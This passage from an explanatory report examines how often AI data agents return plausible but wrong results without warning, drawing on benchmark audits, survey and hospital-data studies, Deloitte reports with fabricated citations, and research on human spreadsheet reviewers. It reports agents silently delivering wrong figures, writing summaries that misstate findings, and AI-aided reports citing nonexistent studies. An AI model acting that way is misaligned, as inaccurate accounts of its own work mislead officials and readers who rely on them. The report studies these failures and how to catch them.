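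Without such a line, someone has to read the record and notice the missing row. Betty looked up the crime chart's history because she already suspected an error, but a councillor who sees a plausible score of 21,000 has no such reason to look.

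## How often AI agents return wrong results without warning

Tests of data agents usually report the share of answers that were right, but a councillor looking at a plausible score needs to know how many of the answers that agents deliver without warning are wrong. Yan and colleagues, whose paper described the 25-row table and the lost year of data, counted these errors directly.

### An audit of 1,054 tasks

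The audit covered DS-STAR, an agent that plans an analysis, writes the code, and then has a language model check the results and revise the plan. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a lighter model than the leading ones. The tasks came from three benchmarks: DA-Code (500 tasks in data cleaning, exploration and machine learning), DABStep (450 questions about financial data) and KramaBench (104 research questions that need many files).

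DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those, it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. In another 84, it delivered nothing, and the remaining 91 fit neither description.

The same 405 errors give three quite different percentages:

| Share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that scored zero | 405 / 580 | 69.8% |
| All tasks | 405 / 1,054 | 38.4% |
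| Delivered answers | 405 / 970 | 41.8% |

The last figure is the relevant one for someone holding a finished memo, because it leaves out the tasks that produced no memo. The first figure is a poor measure of how safe an agent is. If a much better agent failed only 50 of the 1,054 tasks, delivering nothing in two and a silent error in 48, silent errors would make up 96% of its failures but under 5% of its delivered answers.

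Yan and colleagues gave each silent error one main cause. The examples below apply the five types to the cooling-centre request:

| Type of error | Share of delivered answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | The agent counts hot days in the wrong year |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | The join drops Harbour |
| Wrong calculation | 11.8% for these three together | The agent averages district rates without allowing for population |
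| Wrong output | | The agent names one district when the council wanted a ranking |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | | The agent invents a figure for a district with no data |

Choosing the wrong data or rows was therefore a more common cause than damaging the data afterwards. *Data Analysis in the Wild* found a similar pattern in questions about government datasets. The most common cause of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers was a missing filter (32.4%), such as one to exclude rows of totals. Faulty transformations came next (23.2%), typically dates with the day and month swapped or numbers such as "1,234,567" that the code left as text.

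The audit is an imperfect measure of how often agents err. More than half of the zeros came from DABStep, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different total. Yan and colleagues also chose DS-STAR as a rival to their own system, which checks operations as they run and cut the silent errors to 289. But DS-STAR was not a weak rival, since it was the strongest existing agent they tried on two of the three benchmarks.

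The count may also be too low, because it covers only answers that scored zero. KramaBench gives partial credit on questions that call for an estimate. If the true value is *y* and the agent answers *ŷ*, the score is 1 / (1 + |*ŷ* − *y*| / |*y*|). An agent that reports 2,000 residents when there are 1,000 gets 0.5. A wrong number never scores zero under this rule, so the count excludes wrong estimates, however large the error.

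### How people score on the same questions

*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the three to the council's request, because the agent has to find its data as well as analyse it. The benchmark contains about 1,700 files from 24 sources in archaeology, astronomy, biomedicine, environmental science, law and wildfire prevention. Its questions are based on the findings of published studies. For each question, one person wrote a solution, a second solved it independently, and a third compared the two.

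The files are untidy, and about 61% of the tasks need more than one file or more than three calculation steps. In 2025 the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 50%. It scored 59% when Lai and colleagues gave it only the files it needed, so finding the data accounted for less than half of the difficulty.

Human experts scored 0.768 out of 1. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the best agent score with all the files was 0.738, from their own system running on GPT-5.6 Luna. DS-STAR scored 0.484 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.530 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing DS-STAR's model therefore raised the score by 0.046, while replacing DS-STAR with their system on GPT-5.6 Luna raised it by 0.208.

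The human score is an average, not the best anyone can do. People got every biomedical question right but scored only 0.583 in archaeology and 0.662 on wildfires, where the best agent reached 0.809. The score also doesn't show how people failed. An analyst who writes "I couldn't find the 2014 file" and one who uses the 2013 file without saying so may both score zero, but only the second misleads the reader.

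### Errors that change the conclusion

A wrong value in a table matters most when it changes what someone concludes. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) traced errors from the prepared data into the analysis, using Next Steps, a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Rules on personal data often forbid researchers from sending such records to an outside company, so the study tested eight open models small enough to run on a good personal computer.

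The agents had to prepare 102 variables, such as ethnicity, income and housing tenure, by combining answers from several rounds of the survey. The researchers compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced people had prepared and independently reviewed. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched.

The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly. Ministral 3 14B created 95.4% of the requested variables but got only 52.6% right, the lowest share among the models that produced anything usable. Its scripts ran without warnings and its tables looked well formed. An even smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, couldn't follow the format that the agent software required and produced no valid output, so its failure was obvious.

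Nixon and colleagues then ran six simple regressions on the prepared data, each measuring the average difference between two groups. Gemma 4 31B's data gave exactly the same results as the reference in all six. Ministral's data gave these results for income at age 32:

| Comparison | Reference (95% interval) | Ministral 3 14B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| In paid work at 19, or not | −£38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | £10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
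| White or Black African | £54.2 (−6.0 to 114) | £165 (106 to 224) |
| Male or female | £46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | £38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |

Ministral coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so the analysis apparently treated them as real answers. A clear difference by work history disappeared, and an uncertain difference by ethnicity became large and seemingly certain. A policy officer could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either result. Its data gave correct or nearly correct results for body mass index, so a reviewer who checked only those regressions would have approved the dataset.

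Gemma's perfect match on these six comparisons is encouraging, but about 14% of its variables still failed the cell-by-cell test, often because it had coded missing answers differently. That coding didn't affect the comparisons, but it could affect a study of who refuses to answer. The instructions were also unusually detailed and explained how to derive each variable. With brief instructions, closer to what a council officer would type, no model got more than about 63% of its variables right.

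A study of hospital data by Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, shows how a stronger model can go wrong. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine of the 27 runs it only proposed research questions, in another nine it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan the researchers had written.

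When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 in the main analysis. The code used a strict inequality, which excludes anyone exactly on a threshold, as "over 65" excludes people aged 65. The error could not be seen in the headline result, because the typical time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not the 184 eyes were included.

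When the agent had the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. But several runs made a different error by including the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan included an instruction to leave it out and the reason why. In the published study, for every five extra letters a patient could read at the start, the eye was 43% more likely to reach good vision at any given moment. In four runs, this figure was between 22% and 26%.

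The agent also wrote a summary for each of the 17 completed analyses. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had a minor problem and two contained errors that could have misled a doctor. In one of those two, the agent claimed that one drug was better at restoring good vision, which the original study had not found. In the other, it reversed the effect of a patient's initial eyesight and presented the result as a paradox. These results come from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned.

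*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), from the US policy research firm Mathematica, reports tests on 35 tasks that are closer to what a city might request. The tasks use individual records from the American Community Survey, each with a weight, which is the number of people that respondent represents. If one respondent is poor and represents 150 people, and another isn't poor and represents 50, the poverty rate is 75%. An agent that ignores the weights will report 50%, which doesn't look wrong.

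A companion article with the same title by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) reports that the models answered 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions correctly when they could run code on the data. ChatGPT 5.1 answered all the questions about cause and effect correctly, but not all the population estimates, although the estimates are usually simpler. The remaining 8% to 25% of descriptive answers can't all be counted as silent errors, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish a wrong number from a failed run. Vague column names and poor documentation lowered all the models' scores.

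### When the answer key is wrong

All these rates are accurate only if the reference answer is right. A faulty answer key can make a good agent score poorly. For example, Wu and colleagues found that the code for the published eye study did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) re-examines ELT-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which an agent must extract data from several sources, load it into a database and transform it into a total of 203 finished tables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 46 right. The researchers had an AI model investigate every column that didn't match the answer key, and an engineer reviewed all its reports.

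There were 660 such columns across 81 tasks. The benchmark was at fault in 33% of the columns, and 82.7% of the tasks had at least one of these faults. Most of the affected columns were correct but in a form that the scoring program rejected. In a few cases, the answer key itself made no sense. For example, one column was supposed to mark posts by the "most influential user" of a website, but the key marked posts by users with a reputation score of 995, who ranked 306th.

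Some of the supposed faults are less clear-cut. The agent gave Aruba's economic growth rate as 0.0441, while the answer key had 4.41. Zanoli and colleagues reasonably count both as correct, since one is a fraction and the other a percentage. But a councillor who sees 0.0441 under the heading "growth rate" could easily read it as 0.04%. In a memo, this would be the scale mismatch described earlier, even though the calculation was right.

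After the researchers corrected the scoring and removed 30 unreliable columns, the agent's score rose from 46 correct tables (22.66%) to 66 (32.51%). The faulty answer keys had therefore understated its ability considerably, but 137 tables were still wrong. The agent caused 442 of the 660 mismatched columns. In 157 of these, it had used the wrong type of join, often an inner join that dropped valid rows, as in the Harbour example.

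The answer key used in the DS-STAR audit may contain similar faults. If a third of the 405 silent errors were errors in the key, about 270 would remain, and 28% of delivered answers would still be wrong, down from 41.8%. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks differ and Zanoli and colleagues counted columns rather than answers.

### Whether stronger models fail silently less often

Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer among the best. The strongest models of late 2026 would make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, so the rates above are probably too high for them. Their remaining mistakes might not be easier to see, though.

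As AI models improve, agents should fail less often, but most of the remaining failures should be silent. When code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, and better models are better at fixing the code. A silent error produces no such message to prompt a fix, so visible failures should disappear faster.

The results from ELT-Bench fit this explanation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, loaded all the data correctly in only 37 of the 100 tasks, so most of its failures happened before it had complete data to analyse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks but still failed 91. Of those 91, four failed at loading, six lacked a required table, and 81 had tables whose contents didn't match the answer key. In 12 of those 81, the only errors were in the benchmark itself. Of the other 79 failures, 69 (87%) had the expected tables with wrong values in them.

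*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (November 2026) reports an even higher share in a different kind of work, where agents built computer models of factories to answer questions about them. Apart from attempts that hit a limit, every failure was a model that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. This happened in 30 of 243 models, or about 12%. In half of the 30, the agent stopped two machines during the operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the model counted the break as busy time and showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%.

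Larger models also overlook bad data from other sources. *RITE* (2026) tested this with online shopping tasks in which a tool sometimes returned an explicit error and sometimes a plausible but wrong result (a silent error). Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 57.9% of the explicit errors and 33.6% of the silent ones, while GPT-5.5 noticed 59.4% and 28.0%. Kraishan found a similar gap in older models, though with different tasks and a different definition of noticing.

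In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three frontier models, Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 57.8% of tests on real data services that were failing silently. On the paper's benchmark, they were right 92.1% of the time when the data was sound. Neither paper shows how often real services fail this way, so the 57.8% measures how vulnerable the models are to such failures, not how often users would get wrong answers.

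The type of mistake also seems to change. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi and colleagues found that stronger models less often misunderstood the question or picked the wrong variable, but still chose unsuitable methods and misjudged how variables were related. A reader usually needs some statistical training to spot an unsuitable method, but can spot the wrong variable from a column heading.

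Together these results suggest that stronger agents give fewer wrong answers overall, but that a larger share of their failures are silent. The evidence that they give fewer wrong answers is strong. The evidence on silent failures comes from a few studies with different tasks, none of which tested the same questions on models ranging from weak to the best now available.

### From benchmark rates to a city's own questions

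None of these studies sampled the questions that councils ask, so the 41.8% can't be read as the chance that a municipal memo is wrong. Benchmark designers look for difficult questions. *Data Analysis in the Wild* excluded questions as too easy when four models all agreed on them. Most of the questions residents ask in Maricopa County are simple lookups, and an agent should get far more of those right.

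Other differences make real work harder. Benchmark questions have one accepted answer, while a question like "which districts most need cooling centres" has several defensible ones. Agents' training data may also include famous datasets, which doesn't help them with a city's own parking records. When Lai and colleagues replaced the real names and numbers in some tasks with invented ones, performance changed by 12 to 16%, which they attribute to agents relying on information from training.

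A memo also usually contains more than one figure. If each of ten figures has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Data Analysis in the Wild* measured this effect by grouping related questions into sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.4% of the individual questions correctly, but got every question right in only 38.9% of the sets.

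Agents become less accurate over a long series of follow-up questions. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on conversations averaging 33 requests, in which a user might change a definition, try a different cutoff and then return to the earlier version. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a conversation. Most benchmark scores come from single questions, but a council that spends an afternoon refining its ranking would be asking a series of questions like those in *LongDS-Bench*.

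A city could better estimate an agent's error rate by testing it on many old questions that the city's own analysts have already answered and checked. If the agent makes no errors on *n* representative questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Sixty correct answers out of 60 would therefore be compatible with an error rate of one in 20. The city would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

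## Errors that reached public bodies

People usually discover a wrong figure in official evidence only if they can work out the right one another way. Wellington City Council, in New Zealand, could do that because the figure was about its own staff.

### The 330 surplus jobs in Wellington

In August 2025 Wellington City Council's new chief executive, Matt Prosser, hired the consultancy Deloitte to look for savings. The report cost NZ$435,000 and came out on 25 November. Its best-known finding was that the council had 330 surplus staff, a figure Deloitte calculated from the ratio of full-time employees to households. Removing them would shrink the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of NZ$33.9 million, according to *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster.

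Two mistakes in the analysis emerged later, and a paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 described more. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists four in all. The table shows the step of the analysis where each one arose and a check that would probably have caught it.

| Mistake | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Double-counted current employees with vacant roles | Combining records | Compare the total with the number of people on the payroll |
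| Counted every employee at a full-time salary | Matching definitions | Compare the computed wage bill with the council's accounts |
| Relied on three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes | Choosing a source | Write the publisher and year beside each figure |
| Assumed that roles with "project" in the title were duplicates | Record linkage | Ask managers about a sample of those roles |

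None of these mistakes would stop a spreadsheet or a program. The news reports don't give Deloitte's arithmetic, but an invented example shows how much a double count can matter. Suppose a council employs 100 people and has 10 vacant posts, and the benchmark for a city of its size is 90 staff. The surplus is 10. If an analyst counts the vacancies as people, the total becomes 110 and the surplus becomes 20, so a 10% error in the count doubles the surplus. Cutting the 10 vacant posts would also save nothing, because nobody is being paid to fill them.

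Wellington's surplus figure was sensitive to error for the same reason. A cut of 330 jobs, or 18.5%, implies a total of about 1,780. The council paper gave 284 as a more accurate surplus. The difference of 46 jobs is under 3% of the workforce but 14% of the original 330.

The salary mistake overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million by confusing headcount with full-time equivalents, as in the earlier example of the two regions' nurses. If the NZ$33.9 million was a yearly saving, and the surplus jobs paid about the average, the report implied a wage bill of roughly NZ$183 million, and the error would be about 12% of that. Anyone who compared the computed wage bill with the one in the council's accounts should have noticed the difference.

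The old data is harder to judge. A comparison between councils needs figures for all of them, and a lobby group's ready-made table may have been the easiest place to get them. But the council could have supplied its own current numbers, and comparing one council's 2025 staffing with another's from 2022 also measures three years of hiring. The "project" rule is a crude false match, since a project accountant and a project engineer share a word but do different jobs. No formula in a staff list would reveal the difference, but a manager could have quickly explained it.

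The council paper called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed", yet its own figure of 284 still points to a large surplus. That figure doesn't allow for other assumptions that may be wrong, the most important of which may be the benchmark itself. On the day of release, the Public Service Association, the union for council workers, objected that the comparison left out services many other councils don't provide, such as social housing, and the 22,000 people who travel into the city each day for work. The union has an interest in opposing job cuts, but its point about commuters is sound, because they use Wellington's streets but aren't in its count of households, and correcting the staff list wouldn't change that.

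It isn't clear that the 330 figure changed any decision. Prosser promised at the time to "critically assess everything in the report". The council had removed 58 roles before the report appeared. In September 2026 it decided to abolish 141 roles in three departments and create 94, a net loss of 47, according to the Public Service Association's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026). In that statement, the union gives budget pressure as the council's reason and criticises the money spent on the report, but does not claim that the report led to the cuts.

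The report's fine print apparently included a warning to validate the assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions, as the Public Service Association pointed out in November 2025. The figure of 330 circulated much more widely than this warning.

### What is known about AI's part

On 1 September 2026, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, told a radio interviewer that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". He did not say how much or which sections. Deloitte, which stood by the report, had said the week before that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate" and that a human has to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions.

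These statements are compatible, and neither establishes whether AI caused the double count. A consultant could have counted the staff in a spreadsheet and asked a chatbot to write the paragraphs around the result, so that AI wrote large chunks of the report but had nothing to do with the error. Or an agent could have merged the staff lists, guessed that "project" meant a duplicate, and passed the total to a person who approved it. The published report would look much the same either way. To tell which happened, someone would need the spreadsheets, any code, and a log of what the consultants asked the software to do.

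Within a week, the union had begun to blur this distinction. In its statement of 7 September, it called the document "an AI-penned report that was based on incorrect and outdated information", presenting the mayor's disputed remark as fact and suggesting that AI authorship explained the data errors.

The mistakes are weak evidence that AI was used, because people make similar ones without it. Wellington has two recent examples, and the accounts of them do not mention AI. Wellington City Council (2023) gave its audit committee an independent review of the benefit-cost calculation for its speed management plans, after an error turned up in a spreadsheet that had already been peer reviewed. In 2024 the region's water company admitted that it had left corporate costs out of its budgeting advice. The omission cost the region's councils NZ$51 million over three years, and staff took four months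 to tell them, according to RNZ's *Independent report scathing about Wellington Water's $51-million error* (2024).

### References that anyone could look up

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee for an A$440,000 report to Australia's federal government that contained AI-generated errors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*. The report, on welfare compliance, cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed invented words to a court. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that he became suspicious when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of.

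Deloitte wrote a report costing more than a million dollars for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations but not to write the report. Fake studies attributed to real researchers are among the easiest errors to expose, because the researchers know what they have written.

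Wellington's errors were much harder for outsiders to find, because they had no way to know how many of the council's posts were vacant.

A third Deloitte report, for the state of Western Australia, had both kinds of error. The A$166,000 study weighed the costs and benefits of merging three universities in Perth: Curtin, Murdoch and the University of Western Australia (UWA). Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The early headlines were about the study's result. Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) reported on 12 October that staff and administrators had vowed to fight the plan.

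Critics, starting with a post on Reddit, found that Deloitte's report cited sources that don't exist. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) shows that by 16 October they were also attacking the report's assumptions and its "nice round numbers". Deloitte called the false references minor errors, and the government told it to correct and reissue the report.

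Guardian Australia found wrong sums in the appendix only after the errors in the references had come to light. Stanciuc reports that two costs for a merger of Curtin and UWA came to A$659 million, but the printed total was A$399 million. This was about as easy to catch as a numerical error can be, because the costs and the total were all on the page and a reader only had to add them up. Even so, it was found only once people already distrusted the document.

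An error of A$260 million could matter a great deal in a study like this. If a project's benefits are 16 times a cost of A$399 million, they are less than 10 times a cost of A$659 million. This comparison is only a guide to scale, because the headline ratio may refer to a different combination of universities. The government said it had been told that the errors don't change the modelling or the findings. That would be true if the model used the right costs and a person or software only printed the wrong total. Nobody has shown whether this is what happened, and AI's stated role in the report did not include arithmetic.

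### The Covid-19 cases that did not fit

In the best-known recent case of records vanishing from official data, which did not involve AI, Public Health England left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of England's daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020. The agency loaded laboratories' results from plain text files, which have no row limit, into an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows per sheet. Each case took up several rows, so a sheet was full after about 1,400 cases, and the rest did not reach the national system.

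The daily totals stayed plausible because most cases still got through. The people whose cases were missing had received their test results as normal, so they had no reason to complain. But contact tracers worked from the same incomplete data, so for up to about a week they didn't call these people to ask whom they had met.

In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the accident to estimate the harm caused by the delay. Some parts of England had many more delayed cases than others, largely by chance. Fetzer and Graeber compared how the epidemic developed in these areas, and linked the failure to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. The estimate depends on the badly affected areas being otherwise similar to the rest. A spreadsheet is more likely to overflow where cases are already rising, which would make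 the failure look more harmful than it was. Fetzer and Graeber adjusted for earlier differences in the spread of the virus, but they can't rule this out entirely.

As in the Harbour example, fewer rows came out than went in. Comparing the number of cases in each laboratory file with the number loaded would have exposed the fault on the first day. A modern agent would probably read the text files with code and avoid that particular limit, but it could easily meet a similar one. Some open data services return only the first 1,000 rows of a table unless the agent requests more, so an agent that doesn't may get a table that looks complete but is missing rows.

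### Whether an agent's own error has entered a decision

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a data agent introduced a join or unit error and an official decision relied on the result. The closest cases are Wellington and Western Australia, where official evidence contained wrong numbers and some AI was used, but nothing public connects the errors to the AI use. Bad data or faulty calculations clearly did affect officials' actions in other cases, such as the English tests, the suspended Child Benefit payments and the undersized rail loans, but none of those cases involved an AI agent.

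One explanation for the lack of known cases is that few errors have occurred. Officials have only recently had tools that let an agent assemble evidence, and most confirmed use by public bodies is for simple lookups. A city that rarely uses agents for analysis will have few agent errors in its decisions, even if the agents are unreliable.

The other explanation is that such errors are much less likely to be found. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. A journalist can compile such a list because the evidence is in the documents themselves, whereas a district dropped from a dataset leaves no such evidence.

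To illustrate with invented numbers how far this could distort the picture, suppose 50 official reports contain a false reference and another 50 contain a bad join. If outsiders catch 60% of the false references but only 2% of the bad joins, the public will hear about 30 false references and, on average, one bad join, although the two errors are equally common. There is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that it will hear of no bad joins. Any that do surface must still be traced to an agent rather than a person, which has not happened in Wellington even though the council, the mayor and the press have all looked at the same report.

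People also have more reason to check reports that threaten them. A claim that a council has 330 surplus staff threatens those staff and their union, and a plan to merge three universities alarms everyone who works at them. But a ranking that sends a cooling centre to Millfield threatens nobody who knows about it, and nobody has an obvious reason to challenge an error that makes a popular programme look slightly cheaper. News reports therefore can't provide an error rate, however many there are. An auditor could estimate one by drawing official analyses at random, including those nobody has complained about, and recalculating their main figures from the original data.

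## What human reviewers catch and miss

During the Wellington dispute, Deloitte said that a human has to sign off on any analysis. How well that safeguard works depends on how many errors the person finds. Researchers have measured this for decades, mostly in spreadsheets.

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because their errors are usually silent too. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that a programming mistake often causes a crash, while a spreadsheet mistake usually produces a wrong number. Programmers learned from crashes how often they made mistakes, but spreadsheet users had no similar feedback.

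### How often people make mistakes

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent years collecting studies of spreadsheet errors. The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells in which someone made a mistake. It excludes cells that are wrong only because they use a wrong number from another cell. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports an average rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone. Programmers make errors at a similar rate, in 1.9 to 3.7% of lines of code across four large industry datasets.

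Panko combined six sets of detailed audits, covering 85 real spreadsheets, and 94% of the spreadsheets had errors. Auditors can count only the mistakes they find, whereas researchers in a laboratory know the right answers and can count every mistake.

Other writers have repeated that figure as if it described spreadsheets in general. For example, Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023) write in *Spreadsheet quality assurance* that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contained faults, but they cite older publications for this and did no new audit. Most of the 85 spreadsheets came from commercial audits, so they were probably larger or more important than average.

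An earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), lists audits of 367 spreadsheets and reports errors in 24% of them, much lower than the 94% figure, which excludes the two oldest audits. Most of the 367 spreadsheets came from a 1992 audit that counted only errors large enough to require extra tax. Panko considered most of the older audits unlikely to catch a majority of errors.

Powell, Lawson and Baker examined 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using and found errors in 0.8 to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how an error was defined. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), they then estimated the effect of the errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Many errors changed no result and others affected only unimportant parts, but some substantially changed key figures. According to *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), one of the five organisations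 supplied five workbooks with no errors, which Powell's team called "works of art".

More recently, Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 failures reported in the news from 1995 to 2026 and attributed 71 of them to wrong formulas, wrong entries or mistakes in moving data. In one 2026 case, a misplaced row in a spreadsheet California used to distribute school funding gave Sutter County about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed the excess and returned it. Like other collections of news reports, this one can't provide an error rate.

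People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate how likely they are to have made mistakes. In one experiment in Panko's 2000 review, students estimated the chance that they had made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When the class heard this result, well over half raised their hands to say they were among the 14% with no errors.

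Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they catch and never learning about the ones they miss. Reviewers have the same bias. They feel effective after finding three errors, and they conclude that the spreadsheet is correct if they find none.

### The chance that an error remains

Even a low error rate adds up over a long calculation. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at one step. The chance that the step is right is 1 − *e*. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

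1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of a mistake per step and 100 steps, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

If a reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the errors, with the same chance of finding each one, the remaining error rate is 0.4% per step. After review, 33% of the analyses (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) would still contain an error. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates, including Panko's laboratory average.

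| Chance of a mistake per step | At least one error in 25 steps | In 100 steps | In 100 steps, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 33% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | 79% |

Powell and colleagues found that many errors don't affect the result, so these percentages overstate the chance that the final answer is wrong. The formula also overstates the chance of any error if errors come in clusters. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step analysis has one error on average. If a single misunderstanding always caused five errors, at most one in five such analyses would have any.

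Reviewers find some kinds of error far more easily than others, so the errors that remain after review are mostly hard to see.

### Which errors inspectors miss

The 60% in this calculation is the average that Panko's 2016 review gives for nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people looked for errors in spreadsheets.

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which sixty students inspected a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all three of its members had missed. The groups only pooled their members' lists, and one group dropped an error that a member had found.

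If each person had a 63% chance of finding each error, three people would together miss only 0.37³, or 5%, of them. The groups missed far more because some errors were hard for everyone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) took people who had worked alone and calculated that groups of three would have found 81% of errors between them, averaged over every possible group. A second and third reviewer therefore help, even if they work separately and then combine their findings, but they miss more than the 5% calculated above. In the example with 100 steps, a group that found 83% of errors would leave a 16% chance that at least one remained.

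Panko sorts errors that change a number into three types. A mechanical error is a slip, such as typing 2,040 residents instead of 2,400. A logic error is a wrong method or a wrongly written formula, such as averaging district rates without allowing for population. An omission error leaves out something that belongs in the calculation, such as Harbour. In one experiment, 45% of people's mistakes were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical.

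According to Panko's 2000 review, spreadsheet inspectors find close to 90% of typing and pointing slips in short formulas, but far fewer logic errors, omissions and slips in long formulas.

Aurigemma and Panko had students inspect spreadsheets containing mistakes that other students had made while building them, because planted errors may be easier or harder to see than real ones. The inspectors found 54 of 97 errors, or 56%. They caught 69% of the errors in which the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly. They caught 48% of those in which the idea itself was wrong, such as a correctly typed formula for the wrong calculation, which looks normal on the page.

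An experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko also report, shows how widely detection varies. Anderson planted 15 errors and asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, to find them. They found 37% overall. The table gives some of the results:

| Planted error | People who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% |
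| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| A formula adds values it should not | 17% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% |
| A mistake in a VLOOKUP formula | 6% |

VLOOKUP finds a value in another table by matching a key, so it is the closest thing to a join that most spreadsheet users know. Only one of the planted errors involved VLOOKUP, so the 6% is not a general detection rate for bad joins. That error was among the hardest to find, as was the number stored as text, a fault that can stop two area codes from matching.

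The top row seems to contradict Panko's view that omissions are especially hard to find. Omissions are probably easier to find when something on the page points to what is missing. An inspector can see that a total leaves out the sheet's row for staff costs, but there is no such row to notice if the builder never thought of staff costs.

Choosing a more experienced reviewer may not reduce the number of missed errors. In one study that Panko cites, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but did not find more errors.

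Many organisations don't inspect formulas at all, and instead a colleague checks whether the results seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, accepts this as a first step but found no evidence that it substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones. The reviewer usually has no known answer to compare with the result, as with Millfield's score of 21,000.

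### Gene names that turn into dates

Genetics offers a test of whether publicizing an error helps people catch it. Some human genes had names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone opens a list of genes in Microsoft Excel, the program can change SEPT2 to "2-Sep" without warning. Researchers first described the problem in 2004.

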